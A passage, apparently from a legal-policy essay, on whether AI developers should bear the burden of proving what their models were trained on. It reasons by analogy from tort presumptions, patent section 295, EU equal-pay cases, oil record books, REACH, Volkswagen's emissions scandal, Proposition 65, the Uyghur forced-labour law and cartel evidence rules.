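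A law requiring developers to keep records would only partly change this. According to the rule's official notes, breaking a separate record-keeping duty doesn't by itself prove that a party failed in its duties in a particular lawsuit. Joseph thinks the breach could still count in two ways. If the developer knew of the duty and normally obeyed it, a court might infer that a single lapse was deliberate. If the duty exists to protect authors, a court might conclude that a lawsuit by an author was foreseeable. Legislators who want a missing record to have a definite consequence would do better to write that consequence into the statute.

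Rule 37(e) does not help when nobody made a record. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* gives this as a reason to look beyond penalties for destroying evidence, because a developer can design its training process to leave no records.

### A duty to explain

A presumption burdens the developer more than Rule 37(e) does, because the developer has to offer evidence even if it has not hidden or destroyed any. For example, if a sender proves that she mailed a letter, the court treats it as received unless the addressee offers evidence that it never came.

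Under *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party a presumption is directed against has to produce evidence but doesn't have to convince anyone. *Federal Rule 301* explains that the evidence is sufficient if a reasonable jury could believe it. The presumption then drops out of the case, which lawyers call the "bursting bubble" theory. The Supreme Court originally proposed a stronger rule that also shifted the burden of persuasion. Congress rejected it but can still adopt it for particular subjects. An ordinary presumption mainly gives the novelist a company witness her lawyers can question.

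Courts can also demand an explanation without a formal presumption. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen without it. Traditionally, the accuser also had to show that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm. The California Supreme Court greatly loosened this requirement in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). PastPaperHero's *Ybarra v. Spangard* describes how Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a pain near his right shoulder that developed into paralysis and muscle wasting. Having been unconscious, he couldn't say which of the doctors and nurses had injured him, or how. The trial court threw out his case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that everyone who had been in charge of him owed an initial explanation because they, unlike him,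 had access to the evidence.

Formally, *Ybarra* imposed a burden of production. But at the new trial the staff testified that they had seen nothing go wrong, and the judge held them liable anyway. A few years later, in *Dierman v. Providence Hospital*, the California Supreme Court heard an appeal from a patient injured when something exploded above her face while a surgeon was removing a wart from her nose. The jury had believed the defendants, but the majority found the evidence insufficient to support the verdict, over Justice Traynor's objection. In *Raber v. Tumin*, a judge writing separately complained that *Ybarra* had created a new rule about the burden of proof while claiming to extend an old one about circumstantial evidence.

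*Ybarra* therefore shows that a duty to explain can turn into a duty to persuade when the judge isn't satisfied with the explanation. That change can make people liable for an injury they didn't cause. Probably only one or two people hurt Ybarra's shoulder, and the others were liable because they couldn't say who had done it.

Like Ybarra, who was unconscious during his operation, the novelist did not see what happened when the developer trained its model. But her two suspicious sentences are weaker evidence than his shoulder injury. An appendix operation does not paralyse an arm unless someone is at fault, whereas a model could have picked up her sentences innocently from a fan page.

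Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would apply a version of the doctrine to injuries caused by AI. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, the injured party would meet its burden of production on the developer's carelessness and could go to a jury without further evidence. Ramakrishnan doesn't think the old test of exclusive control would help much here, because control does little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. The doctrine would instead apply when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or that violates a clear expectation of safety. Geistfeld, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), cautions that harm caused by an AI system does not necessarily mean the system malfunctioned.

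One of Ramakrishnan's arguments is that even an accuser who obtains the developer's files may struggle to find someone able and willing to interpret them in court, since many outside evaluators used to work for the leading laboratories and depend on them for access to models. But he also warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate their own models' dangers. That is a serious drawback for rules about capability thresholds, where the missing evidence is often a test that nobody ran. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages when a developer injures someone and had not looked for or disclosed the harm.

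### A duty to prove innocence

Four years after *Ybarra*, the same court openly moved the burden of persuasion in *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired at a quail in the direction of their companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet that could have come from either gun hit him in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his, and since neither could, it held both liable for the whole injury.

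The hunters had no better access to the evidence than Summers did. The court shifted the burden of proof to them because he had already proved that both were careless, and it seemed unfair for both to escape liability when he couldn't tell which one had injured him. This makes *Summers* a poor precedent for presuming that a developer broke a rule. It would help the novelist only if she had shown that two developers had each taken her book but she couldn't tell which one had caused her loss.

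A much closer analogy comes from patent law. An American patent can cover a way of making a product as well as the product itself, and a chemical may look much the same whichever process made it. The factory may also be abroad, beyond the reach of an American court. In 1988 Congress responded with section 295 of the patent statute, which appears in the United States Code under the heading *Presumption* (2021). A court must presume that a product was made by the patented process if it finds two things:

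1. There is a substantial likelihood that the product was made that way.
2. The patent owner made a reasonable effort to find out which process the manufacturer used, and could not.

The accused company then carries the burden of persuasion and must establish that the product was *not* made by the patented process.

IPWatchdog's *Section 295's Potent but Overlooked Remedy in Process Patent Cases* (2020) reviews how courts have applied both conditions. Congress had suggested that a patent owner might show a substantial likelihood through telltale impurities in the product, or through proof that no other process made economic sense. In one drug case, the patent owner failed because its expert had said only that use of the process was possible. In a case about farm chemicals, laboratory tests, admissions and cost evidence were enough, even though the supplier's president denied using the process.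 JD Supra's *Burden Shifted to Accused Infringer* reports another case in which the judge shifted the burden, involving a patent on using a catalyst within a certain range of quantities.

Courts have also required real effort. A jewellery patent owner who had merely sent letters to the defendants got nowhere, but succeeded after sending a witness to the supplier's factories. And the accused company needs time to prepare its answer. A Texas court objected when a patent owner waited until the very end of the evidence-gathering period to raise section 295. (The article's authors were representing the accused retailer in that case.)

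IPWatchdog counted only 47 decisions that cited section 295 in about three decades. Those decisions show that judges can apply such a rule without automatically ruling against everyone accused under it. But the count leaves out any manufacturer that switched to a lawful process out of fear of section 295, so it can't be used to judge whether the rule deters anyone. The number may be small because companies disclose their processes to avoid the presumption, or because the conditions are so demanding that patent owners rarely try to invoke it.

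In a dispute over training data, the counterpart of a telltale impurity might be a misprint that occurs only in one pirated edition of the novel. If the model repeated the misprint, the novelist would have much better evidence than a detail that fans might have discussed. She would also have to demand the file list, question the engineers and perhaps pay for tests before the burden of proof shifted.

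Congress, however, intended section 295 mainly for manufacturers that American courts couldn't compel to disclose their methods. The Senate committee expected the presumption not to apply when the manufacturer had used the process in the United States, because ordinary disclosure should then be enough. By the same reasoning, the analogy is strong for an overseas developer that ignores requests for its files, but weaker for a San Francisco company that a judge can order to hand them over, unless the company has none.

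### Opaque pay systems

European equality law covers employers that hold all the records and set pay in a way outsiders can't follow. In *Danfoss* (C-109/88), which the European Court of Justice decided in 1989, a Danish company paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage but added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training. Employees didn't know how the company calculated their supplements. Their union compared the pay of 157 workers and found that men earned 6.85 percent more than women on average, but it couldn't show which supplement caused the gap or that the company had treated any particular woman unfairly.

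The Court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice is not discriminatory. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, workers would have no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay. To meet this burden, the employer has to explain how it applied its criteria, which makes the system transparent. Danfoss could, for example, justify higher pay for workers with more training by showing that the training mattered for their tasks.

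*Danfoss* requires both opacity and a statistical gap. An AI equivalent would combine a developer's refusal to describe its training data with a test result, such as the model completing the novelist's sentences far more often than comparable sentences it could not have seen.

The *Meister* case (C-415/10) shows that a refusal to disclose information is much weaker evidence by itself. Galina Meister, an engineer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for the same software job at a German company. The company rejected her both times without an interview and wouldn't say whether it had hired someone else. She claimed it had discriminated against her because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, but she couldn't compare herself with anyone it might have hired.

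In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But it said a national court could count an employer's refusal to disclose any information as one factor in deciding whether to presume discrimination. The court could also consider facts such as her undisputed qualifications and the two rejections without an interview. The German courts weighed these factors and ruled against her.

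The EU has since gone further with a 2023 directive on pay transparency. An employer that fails to meet its disclosure duties under the directive must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the failure was minor and clearly unintentional. This is an example of the third arrangement described earlier, in which the burden shifts because the accused broke a duty to keep or disclose records. Member states had until June 2026 to adopt the directive, so there has been little time to see whether it changes what employers do.

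### Two proposals for AI

*Copyright Laundering* proposes a presumption that borrows from section 295 and covers models principally derived from an earlier model. A court must have already ruled that the earlier model's training infringed copyright and that fair use didn't excuse it. The new model might count as derived if, for example, the developer started from the old model's internal settings or trained the new one largely on text the old one wrote.

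The developer could answer with a "Provenance Packet" containing digital fingerprints of every dataset, the licences, and a chart showing which saved version of the model came from which. Or it could prove, with independent audits, that it had rebuilt the model on clean data or removed the old model's influence. If the documents didn't settle the matter, a neutral expert would test the model in private. Statistical tests of whether a text was in the training data could support either side's case but not decide it, because of their known error rates.

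The proposal carefully sets out what an innocent developer could show, but the novelist couldn't use it without such an earlier ruling. Its legal basis is also weaker than the comparison with section 295 suggests. Judges would shift the burden of persuasion on their own authority, by treating a clean lineage as a defence that the developer must prove. Congress shifted that burden for patents by statute, which Rule 301 allows. Section 295 is therefore a better precedent for asking Congress for a similar law than for judges acting alone.

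Hiller and Sewell propose a broader rule in *Presumptions of AI Malfunction* (2025). Courts would presume that an AI system is flawed or biased if it is advanced, opaque and used to make consequential decisions about individuals. The developer or vendor could rebut the presumption by explaining how the system reached its decisions. They apply the rule to claims that a hiring tool has a disparate impact, meaning it disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

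The woman in *Danfoss* had to show a pay gap as well as an opaque system, but under Hiller and Sewell's three conditions a court would presume a malfunction from the system's opacity and the importance of its decisions. That presumption would cover most complex hiring tools, including ones that work properly. Kim and Eisler (2026) doubt that opacity is an obstacle. They argue that disparate impact law was built to judge opaque decisions by their outcomes, and that an algorithm is easier to examine than a human manager because it gives the same output each time and an expert can test alternatives. Their argument is persuasive for hiring, where the wrong lies in the outcomes, but not for disputes over training data, because an author can study a model's outputs at length and still not know which files it was trained on.

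### Proving a negative

Defendants often object that nobody can prove a negative, but they can do so when they have a positive account that rules the accusation out. A manufacturer accused under section 295 can show that it used a different process, and Danfoss could have shown how it calculated each supplement. The hunters in *Summers* had no such account to give, and neither did most of the staff who treated Ybarra.

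A developer with a dated and complete file list is in the manufacturer's position. But the list may not prove that the novel was absent, since a copy could be inside a larger file under another name. If the law required proof that no copy existed anywhere in trillions of words, almost every developer would fail. A fair rule would have to specify what proof is enough, perhaps a list made before training and a search of the data for passages from the book.

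Constitutional law also limits what a legislature may presume. In American civil cases, the fact that the accuser proves must have a "rational connection" to the fact that the court presumes. *Copyright Laundering* takes this test from a 1910 Supreme Court decision about railway accidents. In 1976 the Court applied it to the black lung presumptions, including the one that later helped Andrew Ondecko, and upheld them. A presumption based on a model reproducing rare passages from a book would probably pass, but one based only on the model's size would be much harder to defend.

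In criminal cases, European human rights law leaves more room for presumptions than *Winship* does in the United States. Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport in 1979 to collect a parcel of food he was expecting from Zaire, and left with a locked trunk containing ten kilograms of cannabis. An appeal court acquitted him of importing drugs because he might not have known what was in the trunk, but upheld his smuggling conviction under a customs law that presumed the guilt of anyone caught with contraband.

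In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the presumption of innocence. It held that states may use presumptions in criminal law within reasonable limits that take into account what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. The French judges had stayed within those limits because they had examined the evidence and would have acquitted Salabiaku if he had shown that events beyond his control left him no choice.

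The same test can apply to AI regulators, because the Court treats some fines as criminal penalties based on their nature and severity, whatever national law calls them. A presumption that costs a developer a licence fee is therefore easier to justify than one that exposes it to a punitive fine. In either case, the developer needs a real chance to rebut the presumption.

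## Environmental and trade rules that make companies prove compliance

Legislatures sometimes know in advance that evidence will be missing. Oil dumped at sea can disperse before anyone sees it, and a cotton shirt looks the same whoever picked the cotton. So they have passed rules that punish false records, require data before a product goes on sale, or presume a breach until the company disproves it. Several of these rules have been in force long enough to show how companies react to them.

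### Oil at sea

A ship's engine room collects oily waste water. An international treaty, MARPOL, restricts its discharge, but treating the water or paying a port to take it costs money, and a crew that pumps it overboard at night will probably get away with it. The treaty therefore also requires larger ships to log each discharge and disposal in an oil record book. When a ship docks in the United States, the Coast Guard can inspect the book, and prosecutors can bring charges if it is false.

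The leading case began when an engineer on the tanker *Pacific Ruby* told the Coast Guard about unlawful discharges and said that the chief engineer, Kun Yun Jho, had tampered with the pollution-detection equipment. Inspectors boarded the ship in Texas, discussed the record book with Jho and decided that the ship appeared to comply. They found evidence supporting the tip only at a later port stop. Prosecutors charged Jho and the ship's owner, Overseas Shipholding Group, with eight counts of failing to maintain the record book, one for each time the ship had entered an American port with a book the defendants allegedly knew was wrong.

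The trial judge dismissed those counts because the ship flew the flag of the Marshall Islands and the alleged violations occurred outside American waters. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated them in *United States v. Kun Yun Jho* (2008). It held that the duty to "maintain" the book includes making sure that the ship does not enter port with a book known to be inaccurate. Otherwise, a crew could escape the rule by falsifying everything just before arrival. The offence therefore took place in Texas, regardless of where the oil went into the sea. According to *USA v. Korotkiy*, another appeals court has since joined four others in reading the duty this way.

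This solves the jurisdiction problem but only part of the proof problem. Prosecutors must still convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that the book was false and that the defendant knew it, usually by showing that the ship discharged oil the book doesn't mention. They must also charge the right person. In *United States of America v. Matthaios Fafalios*, the Fifth Circuit reversed a chief engineer's conviction because the duty to maintain the book belongs to the master or whoever else has charge of the ship.

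Much of the evidence comes from crew members, whom a court can reward with up to half of the fine. The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, reports that a dozen crew members received $437,500 each in 2007 after Overseas Shipholding Group was fined $37 million. One of them had kept a secret journal hidden inside another book. Whistleblowers helped detect 76 of 100 recent cases, according to *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76 of Last 100 APPS Cases* in Whistleblower Network News, which favours such rewards. The ship insurer West P&I counted about 80 owners and managers and 59 crew members prosecuted between 2003 and 2008.

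The case against Princess Cruise Lines, which agreed to plead guilty in 2016, shows how much enforcement depends on informants. According to the Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping*, a newly hired engineer photographed a "magic pipe" that bypassed the *Caribbean Princess*'s pollution controls. The ship had used it to discharge about 4,227 gallons of oily waste off England in August 2013, while other engineers ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a digital record of a legitimate discharge. Crew members lied to inspectors in England and again in New York. The ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005, so the record-keeping rule did not expose them for eight years. The judge awarded the engineer $1 million.

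Even a record fine did not fully reform Princess. The Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines and its Parent Company Plead Guilty* reports that Princess and its parent, Carnival, later admitted violating their probation and had to pay another $20 million. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012) raised the concern that rewards might lead crew members who see illegal dumping to collect evidence for months and wait for an American port call, instead of reporting it to the company at once so that it could be stopped.

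These figures show that prosecutors can bring charges over a false record when an insider is willing to contradict it. They don't measure how much oil ships still dump, because prosecutors can count only the cases they discover.

### No data, no market

Until the European Union's chemicals law, REACH, took effect in 2007, regulators generally had to show that an existing chemical was dangerous before restricting it, and they often lacked the data. REACH requires companies to provide data first. Under an article headed "No data, no market", a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply a file on its properties. Larger quantities require more safety tests.

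Companies have registered more than 20,000 substances, but many of the files are poor. When the agency examined 286 of them in 2018, 74 percent lacked important safety information. The agency concentrates on files that look doubtful, so the share among all files is probably lower. A company may have skipped a test by arguing that it was unnecessary, or used results from a similar chemical without showing that the two behave alike.

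These files reached the agency's database because registration is much easier to pass than a full review. The agency first checks whether a file is complete. Until 2016 it left this check to software, so a weak excuse for omitting a test could get through if it was in the right field. Experts review the substance of only some files. The law originally required them to check 5 percent, and the EU raised this to 20 percent in 2020. By the end of 2023 they had checked more than 15,000 registrations, about a fifth of the full ones.

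If the experts find a gap, the agency orders the company to fill it. Filling it can take years if it requires new animal studies, and the company can usually keep selling the substance in the meantime. A company with a deficient file therefore gains from delay, even though it formally bears the burden of supplying the data.

REACH has still given regulators far more information than they had before, and they can at least see which tests are missing. A public authority that collected lists of AI training data would have to decide how many lists to check against the data itself. If it checked only that each developer had filed something, a developer might meet the requirement by writing "publicly available web pages".

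### Volkswagen's test results

A company's compliance file can also be complete but false. Carmakers need a certificate for each model before they can sell it in the United States, and they run most of the emissions tests themselves. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected a laboratory test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls fully on during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen eventually acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

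Nobody could tell this from the certificates, because the test results were real measurements of cars that behaved differently in a laboratory than on the road. In 2014, engineers at West Virginia University published measurements they had made for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group. They had fitted portable equipment to three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it.

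California's regulator followed up with its own tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, which made little difference. It admitted to the defeat device in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it explained the results.

Volkswagen always had the burden of proof, and for years it met that burden with misleading data. Regulators had reason to doubt the data once outsiders measured the cars' emissions, and they could press Volkswagen for an answer by refusing the next certificate. It's hard to say which mattered more, but Volkswagen responded to the measurements alone with more than a year of excuses.

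### Warnings in California

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business doesn't have to warn if the exposure is small enough, but the statute requires it to prove this. For a carcinogen, it must show that a lifetime of exposure at that level would pose "no significant risk", which the state's regulations generally define as no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people.

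Here the burden of proof shifts to the business once an accuser shows that its product exposes people to a listed chemical and carries no warning. The accuser doesn't have to show that the amount is dangerous. For many chemicals the state has published "safe harbour" levels, so a business can meet its burden by measuring the exposure and comparing it with the published level. Without such a level, it may need toxicologists to work one out.

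In 2010 a small non-profit sued Starbucks and dozens of other companies because roasting coffee beans produces acrylamide, which California lists as a carcinogen. The companies did not dispute that coffee contains acrylamide but argued that the amounts were harmless. In 2018 a judge ruled that they had not proved this defence and that coffee therefore needed a cancer warning. The non-profit did not have to prove that coffee causes cancer. California's health agency then reviewed the research and adopted a regulation in 2019 exempting coffee, and the companies eventually won.

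Few businesses can afford to litigate for a decade. Private citizens and groups may enforce Proposition 65 even if they have suffered no harm, and they keep a quarter of the civil penalties and can recover their lawyers' fees. If a shop would have to spend $100,000 to prove its product safe and the accuser offers to settle for $40,000, the shop saves $60,000 by paying, even if it is certain to win. Hay and Spier noticed this problem with defendants who carry the burden of proof. California's attorney general recorded 688 private settlements in 2017, worth about $26 million, and roughly three-quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees and costs.

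A still cheaper response is to put a warning on everything. Labels cost almost nothing and the statute doesn't penalise unnecessary ones, so Californians see warnings in car parks and hotels, and on products that may pose no real danger. People who see warnings everywhere have little reason to pay attention to them. The AI equivalent might be a notice on every document that "AI may have been used", which would protect the company without giving readers any useful information.

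Proposition 65 has also made some products safer. Gillette, for example, took a carcinogenic solvent out of its Liquid Paper correction fluid after a suit under the law. Such changes are easy to miss because a product without the chemical needs no warning and attracts no lawsuit. The number of settlements can therefore show that the burden is expensive, but it can't establish whether the benefits justify the expense.

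### Goods from Xinjiang

The United States has banned imports made with forced labour since 1930, yet customs officers stopped none between 2000 and 2015, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026). One reason was an exception, which Congress later removed, for goods that American producers couldn't supply in sufficient quantity. Officials still needed information suggesting that a particular class of goods was made with forced labour. Such information is very hard to get from Xinjiang, a region of China, because inspectors can't count on workers there to speak freely. The United States has concluded that the Chinese government itself imposes forced labour on Uyghurs and other minorities in the region.

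The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang involves forced labour. The presumption also covers the products of any company on a government list. Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026) reports that the list had 190 entries after the government added three Chinese genomics companies in October 2026.

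*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an importer can get goods released after they are stopped on suspicion. The importer can show that the law doesn't apply because no part of the product came from Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can accept that the law applies and rebut the presumption with clear and convincing evidence that nobody used forced labour. Either way, it has 30 days to respond to the detention notice. Customs expects purchase orders, production records and transport documents from every stage of production, and is unlikely to accept sworn statements or redacted papers instead. If the importer is trying to rebut the presumption, missing records for a single supplier can undermine the whole request.

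Most importers would be wise to take the first route, since it is easier to document that cotton came from Texas than that nobody in a factory was coerced. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) observes that few attempts at rebuttal succeed.

The published figures are hard to interpret because customs changed its counting method in 2026. AEB, a trade software company, explains in *The impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA)* that three products on one customs entry used to count as one shipment and now count as three. AEB also gives the fullest recent breakdown under the new method. The older figures below come from Certainty Software, which took them from a summary of a government report.

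| Shipments since June 2022 | Stopped | Released | Denied | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old count, to July 2025 | 16,755 | 5,783 (35%) | 10,274 (61%) | 698 (4%) |
| New count, to 2026 | 69,415 | 41,859 (60%) | 25,292 (36%) | 2,264 (3%) |

Customs refused most of the shipments it stopped under the old count, but released most of them under the new one. Even another full year of data couldn't account for that reversal, so the change of unit probably explains much of it. Large entries with many separate products may have been released more often. In July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security valued the refused shipments at nearly $1 billion, about a quarter of the $3.94 billion that customs had stopped, in a statement carried by HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*.

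Importers have fared worse in recent cases than overall. McAllister and colleagues report that customs detained 17,651 shipments from October 2024 to April 2026 and refused 10,959 of them, or 62 percent.

No version of the count shows how often importers rebutted the presumption, because the data combine successful rebuttals with cases where the law turned out not to apply (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The release rate therefore can't show whether innocent importers can prove their innocence once the presumption covers them, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the law as a model.

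There is better evidence that the law changed what companies buy. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives examples. When customs began detaining vinyl flooring in 2023, imports fell by 48 percent in a year, and American companies moved their purchases away from Xinjiang. The BBC tested tomato paste labelled as Italian and found Chinese tomatoes in some tins sold in Britain and the EU, but in none of those sold in the United States.

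Some of this is diversion. Leading Chinese manufacturers of solar panels set up separate production lines with non-Chinese polysilicon for the American market, which keeps forced labour out of American imports without necessarily reducing it in Xinjiang. The presumption also puts little burden on companies unless customs keeps enforcing it. The value of stopped shipments fell from $1.40 billion in 2024 to about $183 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*, and in July 2025 customs stopped only 14 shipments. In a letter to the government, DeLauro and Krishnamoorthi (2025) and other members of Congress cited a report that companies had noticed the decline and were giving forced labour a lower priority.

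The European Union's own ban on products of forced labour will apply from December 2027, according to Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026). Under it, the authorities must establish that a company's product involved forced labour, but they can rely on other available facts if the company refuses to cooperate.

### What carries over to AI

Physical evidence made several of these rules workable. The engineer on the *Caribbean Princess* could photograph a pipe, and customs laboratories can test a product's isotopes to check whether its claimed origin is plausible. Training a large AI model also leaves physical traces, such as a data centre's electricity use, but they indicate how much computing a developer did, not which books it used. The novelist's closest equivalent to an isotope test is a statistical test for training data, and those tests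 are error-prone.

AI is also harder to inspect at a border. Officials can demand records when a ship docks or a shirt goes through customs, but a model trained abroad can serve American users over the internet without passing an inspector. *Jho* suggests a partial substitute. A legislature could make it an offence to offer a model to the public while holding a training record that the developer knows is false, wherever the training took place. The offence would then occur in the country where the developer sells the model. This could work against a company with customers and bank accounts there, but not against an anonymous group that posts a model for anyone to download.

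Volkswagen had to answer its regulators because it needed certificates for the next year's cars. Most AI developers don't need a licence to release a model, so a regulator that doubted their records would have no certificate to withhold and would have to rely on fines or a court order. The developer could keep selling the model while it contested the case.

Rewards for informants should transfer more easily, since somebody at the developer downloaded the files and colleagues may know about it. The rewards would have to be larger, though, because an engineer with $5 million in company shares has much more to lose than a sailor on a short contract. If courts awarded informants a tenth of the fine, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to cover the loss of those shares.

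Developers also have a harder time correcting mistakes. CSIS describes a German carmaker that discovered a part from a listed company in cars bound for American ports, reported it, and replaced the part while the cars waited. A developer that discovers a pirated novel in its training data can delete the file, but the finished model has already learned from it, and training a new one could be very expensive. This is another reason to announce the rules before training begins.

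An AI law that copied the Xinjiang law's demand for complete documentation would be especially harsh, because a shirt may have half a dozen suppliers while a training set can draw on millions of websites. But a developer with ordinary download logs could answer a narrower question, such as whether it had ever copied files from a particular pirate library.

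## How antitrust law proves secret agreements

Companies that fix prices in secret rarely keep a record of it, and they leave no other physical evidence. Outsiders can see the prices, but the prices may look the same whether or not anyone broke the law.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. One owner raises the price from $3.00 to $3.20 a gallon, and the other sees the sign and does the same an hour later. Lawyers call this "conscious parallelism", and it is legal in the United States and the European Union because each owner decided alone. If the owners had agreed on $3.20 by phone, they would have formed a cartel, and American prosecutors could seek prison sentences. The signs would show the same prices in both cases, so matching prices alone don't prove that the owners agreed.

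### Parallel prices and something more

American courts leave the burden of proving an agreement with the accuser. They accept matching prices as evidence, but they also require at least one further sign of collusion, which they call a "plus factor". The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee, in *In re RealPage* (2023), lists four that courts in its region consider:

- whether the companies' conduct would have been against their own interests if each had acted alone
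- whether they acted uniformly
- whether they exchanged information, or had the chance to
- whether they shared a motive to conspire

Courts usually give the most weight to conduct that would hurt a firm unless its rivals had agreed to act the same way. If one gas station raised its price and kept it there for a month while its customers went to the station across the road, a court would wonder whether the owner was relying on a rival's promise to raise its price too.

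An example shows why courts consider these signs together. Suppose one in ten pairs of stations with matching prices has a secret agreement, and 60 percent of colluding pairs but only 10 percent of innocent ones swap price lists. A pair that swaps lists is 40 percent likely to be colluding, which isn't enough to win a civil suit. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises the probability to 80 percent. A shared motive adds very little, because nearly every seller would like higher prices.

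Anyone who accuses companies of a secret agreement must pass one test before seeing their files and a harder one afterwards. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the first test in *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007). Congress had opened local telephone markets to competition in 1996, but the regional telephone companies obstructed newcomers and stayed out of each other's territories. Their customers sued, inferring that the companies had agreed to do this.

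The Court dismissed the case, holding that a complaint must contain enough facts, which the judge assumes are true, to make an agreement plausible. The facts must give reason to expect that disclosure will reveal evidence of an agreement, but they don't have to show that one is likely. The customers' complaint failed this test because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers, and former monopolies might well prefer to stay in their own territories. Both sides accepted that a complaint would pass if several competitors made complex, unprecedented pricing changes at the same moment for no apparent reason other than an agreement.

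The customers wanted to search seven years of records at some of the largest companies in the country, and the Court worried that the expense could push even innocent defendants to settle. Justice Stevens objected in dissent that the companies hadn't even had to deny the agreement. He would have made them answer the complaint first and relied on judges to limit disclosure.

His approach would help the novelist because the developer would have to admit or deny using her book in a formal court filing, which costs far less than searching its training data. Under the majority's approach, a judge might dismiss her complaint because fan pages are an obvious innocent source. The misprint from a pirated edition would make dismissal much less likely.

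The second test applies after disclosure, when a defendant asks the judge to end the case without a trial. In *Matsushita Electric Industrial Co., Ltd. v. Zenith Radio Corp.* (1986), two American television makers accused 21 Japanese or Japanese-controlled companies of conspiring for two decades to sell televisions at a loss in the United States to drive American rivals out of business. The Supreme Court held that, to reach trial, the accusers needed evidence that "tends to exclude the possibility" that the companies had acted independently.

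The theory made little economic sense to the Court. Twenty years of losses had not produced a monopoly, and Zenith, one of the accusers, and RCA still had the two largest market shares. An accuser with an implausible theory needs stronger evidence than usual, but the test doesn't require proof that excludes every innocent explanation. The Tennessee court quotes an appeals court that called such a requirement "absurd".

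### What European courts presume

European law also requires the accuser to prove the breach. A "concerted practice" in EU law requires that companies coordinated with each other, that they then acted on the market, and that the coordination led to those actions. The law presumes the last of these. Only the companies know how they chose their prices, so requiring an authority to prove that link could defeat almost any case.

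In *Commission v Anic Partecipazioni* (1999), a case about a cartel in the plastic polypropylene, the European Court of Justice held that companies that coordinate and stay in the market are presumed to take account of what they learned from each other, unless they produce evidence to the contrary. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the Court held that this presumption can apply even after a single meeting.

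A similar rule could help in disputes over training data. If the novelist proved that a developer had downloaded a pirate library and then trained a model, the court could presume that the developer used the library in training. The developer could answer with a record showing that it had left those files out. The novelist would still need to prove the download, just as the authority in a cartel case must prove the contact between the companies.

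The contact was hard to prove in the *Eturas* case (C-74/14), which the Court decided in 2016. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment. Eturas ran an online booking system that many Lithuanian travel agencies used. On 25 August 2009, its director emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on cutting the online discount from 4 percent to between 1 and 3 percent. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through the internal mailbox, saying that the system would reduce any discount above 3 percent to 3 percent from 2 pm.

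Lithuania's competition authority decided that 30 travel agencies had colluded by using a shared booking system without objecting to a message announcing a 3 percent cap on discounts. Agencies could still offer customers larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight of them advertised a 3 percent discount on their websites. Some replied that they had never read the message, and some had sold nothing through the system during the period in question.

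The Court separated two questions that the authority had treated as one. The first was whether an agency knew about the message. The Court held that the presumption of innocence prevents a judge from inferring knowledge merely because the administrator sent the message. A judge may presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports that inference, but the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut the presumption, for example by proving that it never received the message or didn't open that part of the system until later.

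The second question was whether an agency that knew about the message had taken part. Here the Court allowed a stronger inference, letting a judge presume that an agency tacitly agreed to the cap if it knew and carried on. If the agency didn't know, the authority needs evidence of agreement beyond the technical limit itself.

| What the authority can prove | What the judge may presume | How an agency can answer |
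|---|---|---|
| The administrator sent the message | Nothing about who knew | It need not answer |
| The message, plus other consistent evidence of knowledge | The agency knew from the day of the message | It did not receive the message, or read it only later |
| The agency knew, and the cap took effect | The agency took part | It objected, reported the cap, or regularly gave larger discounts |

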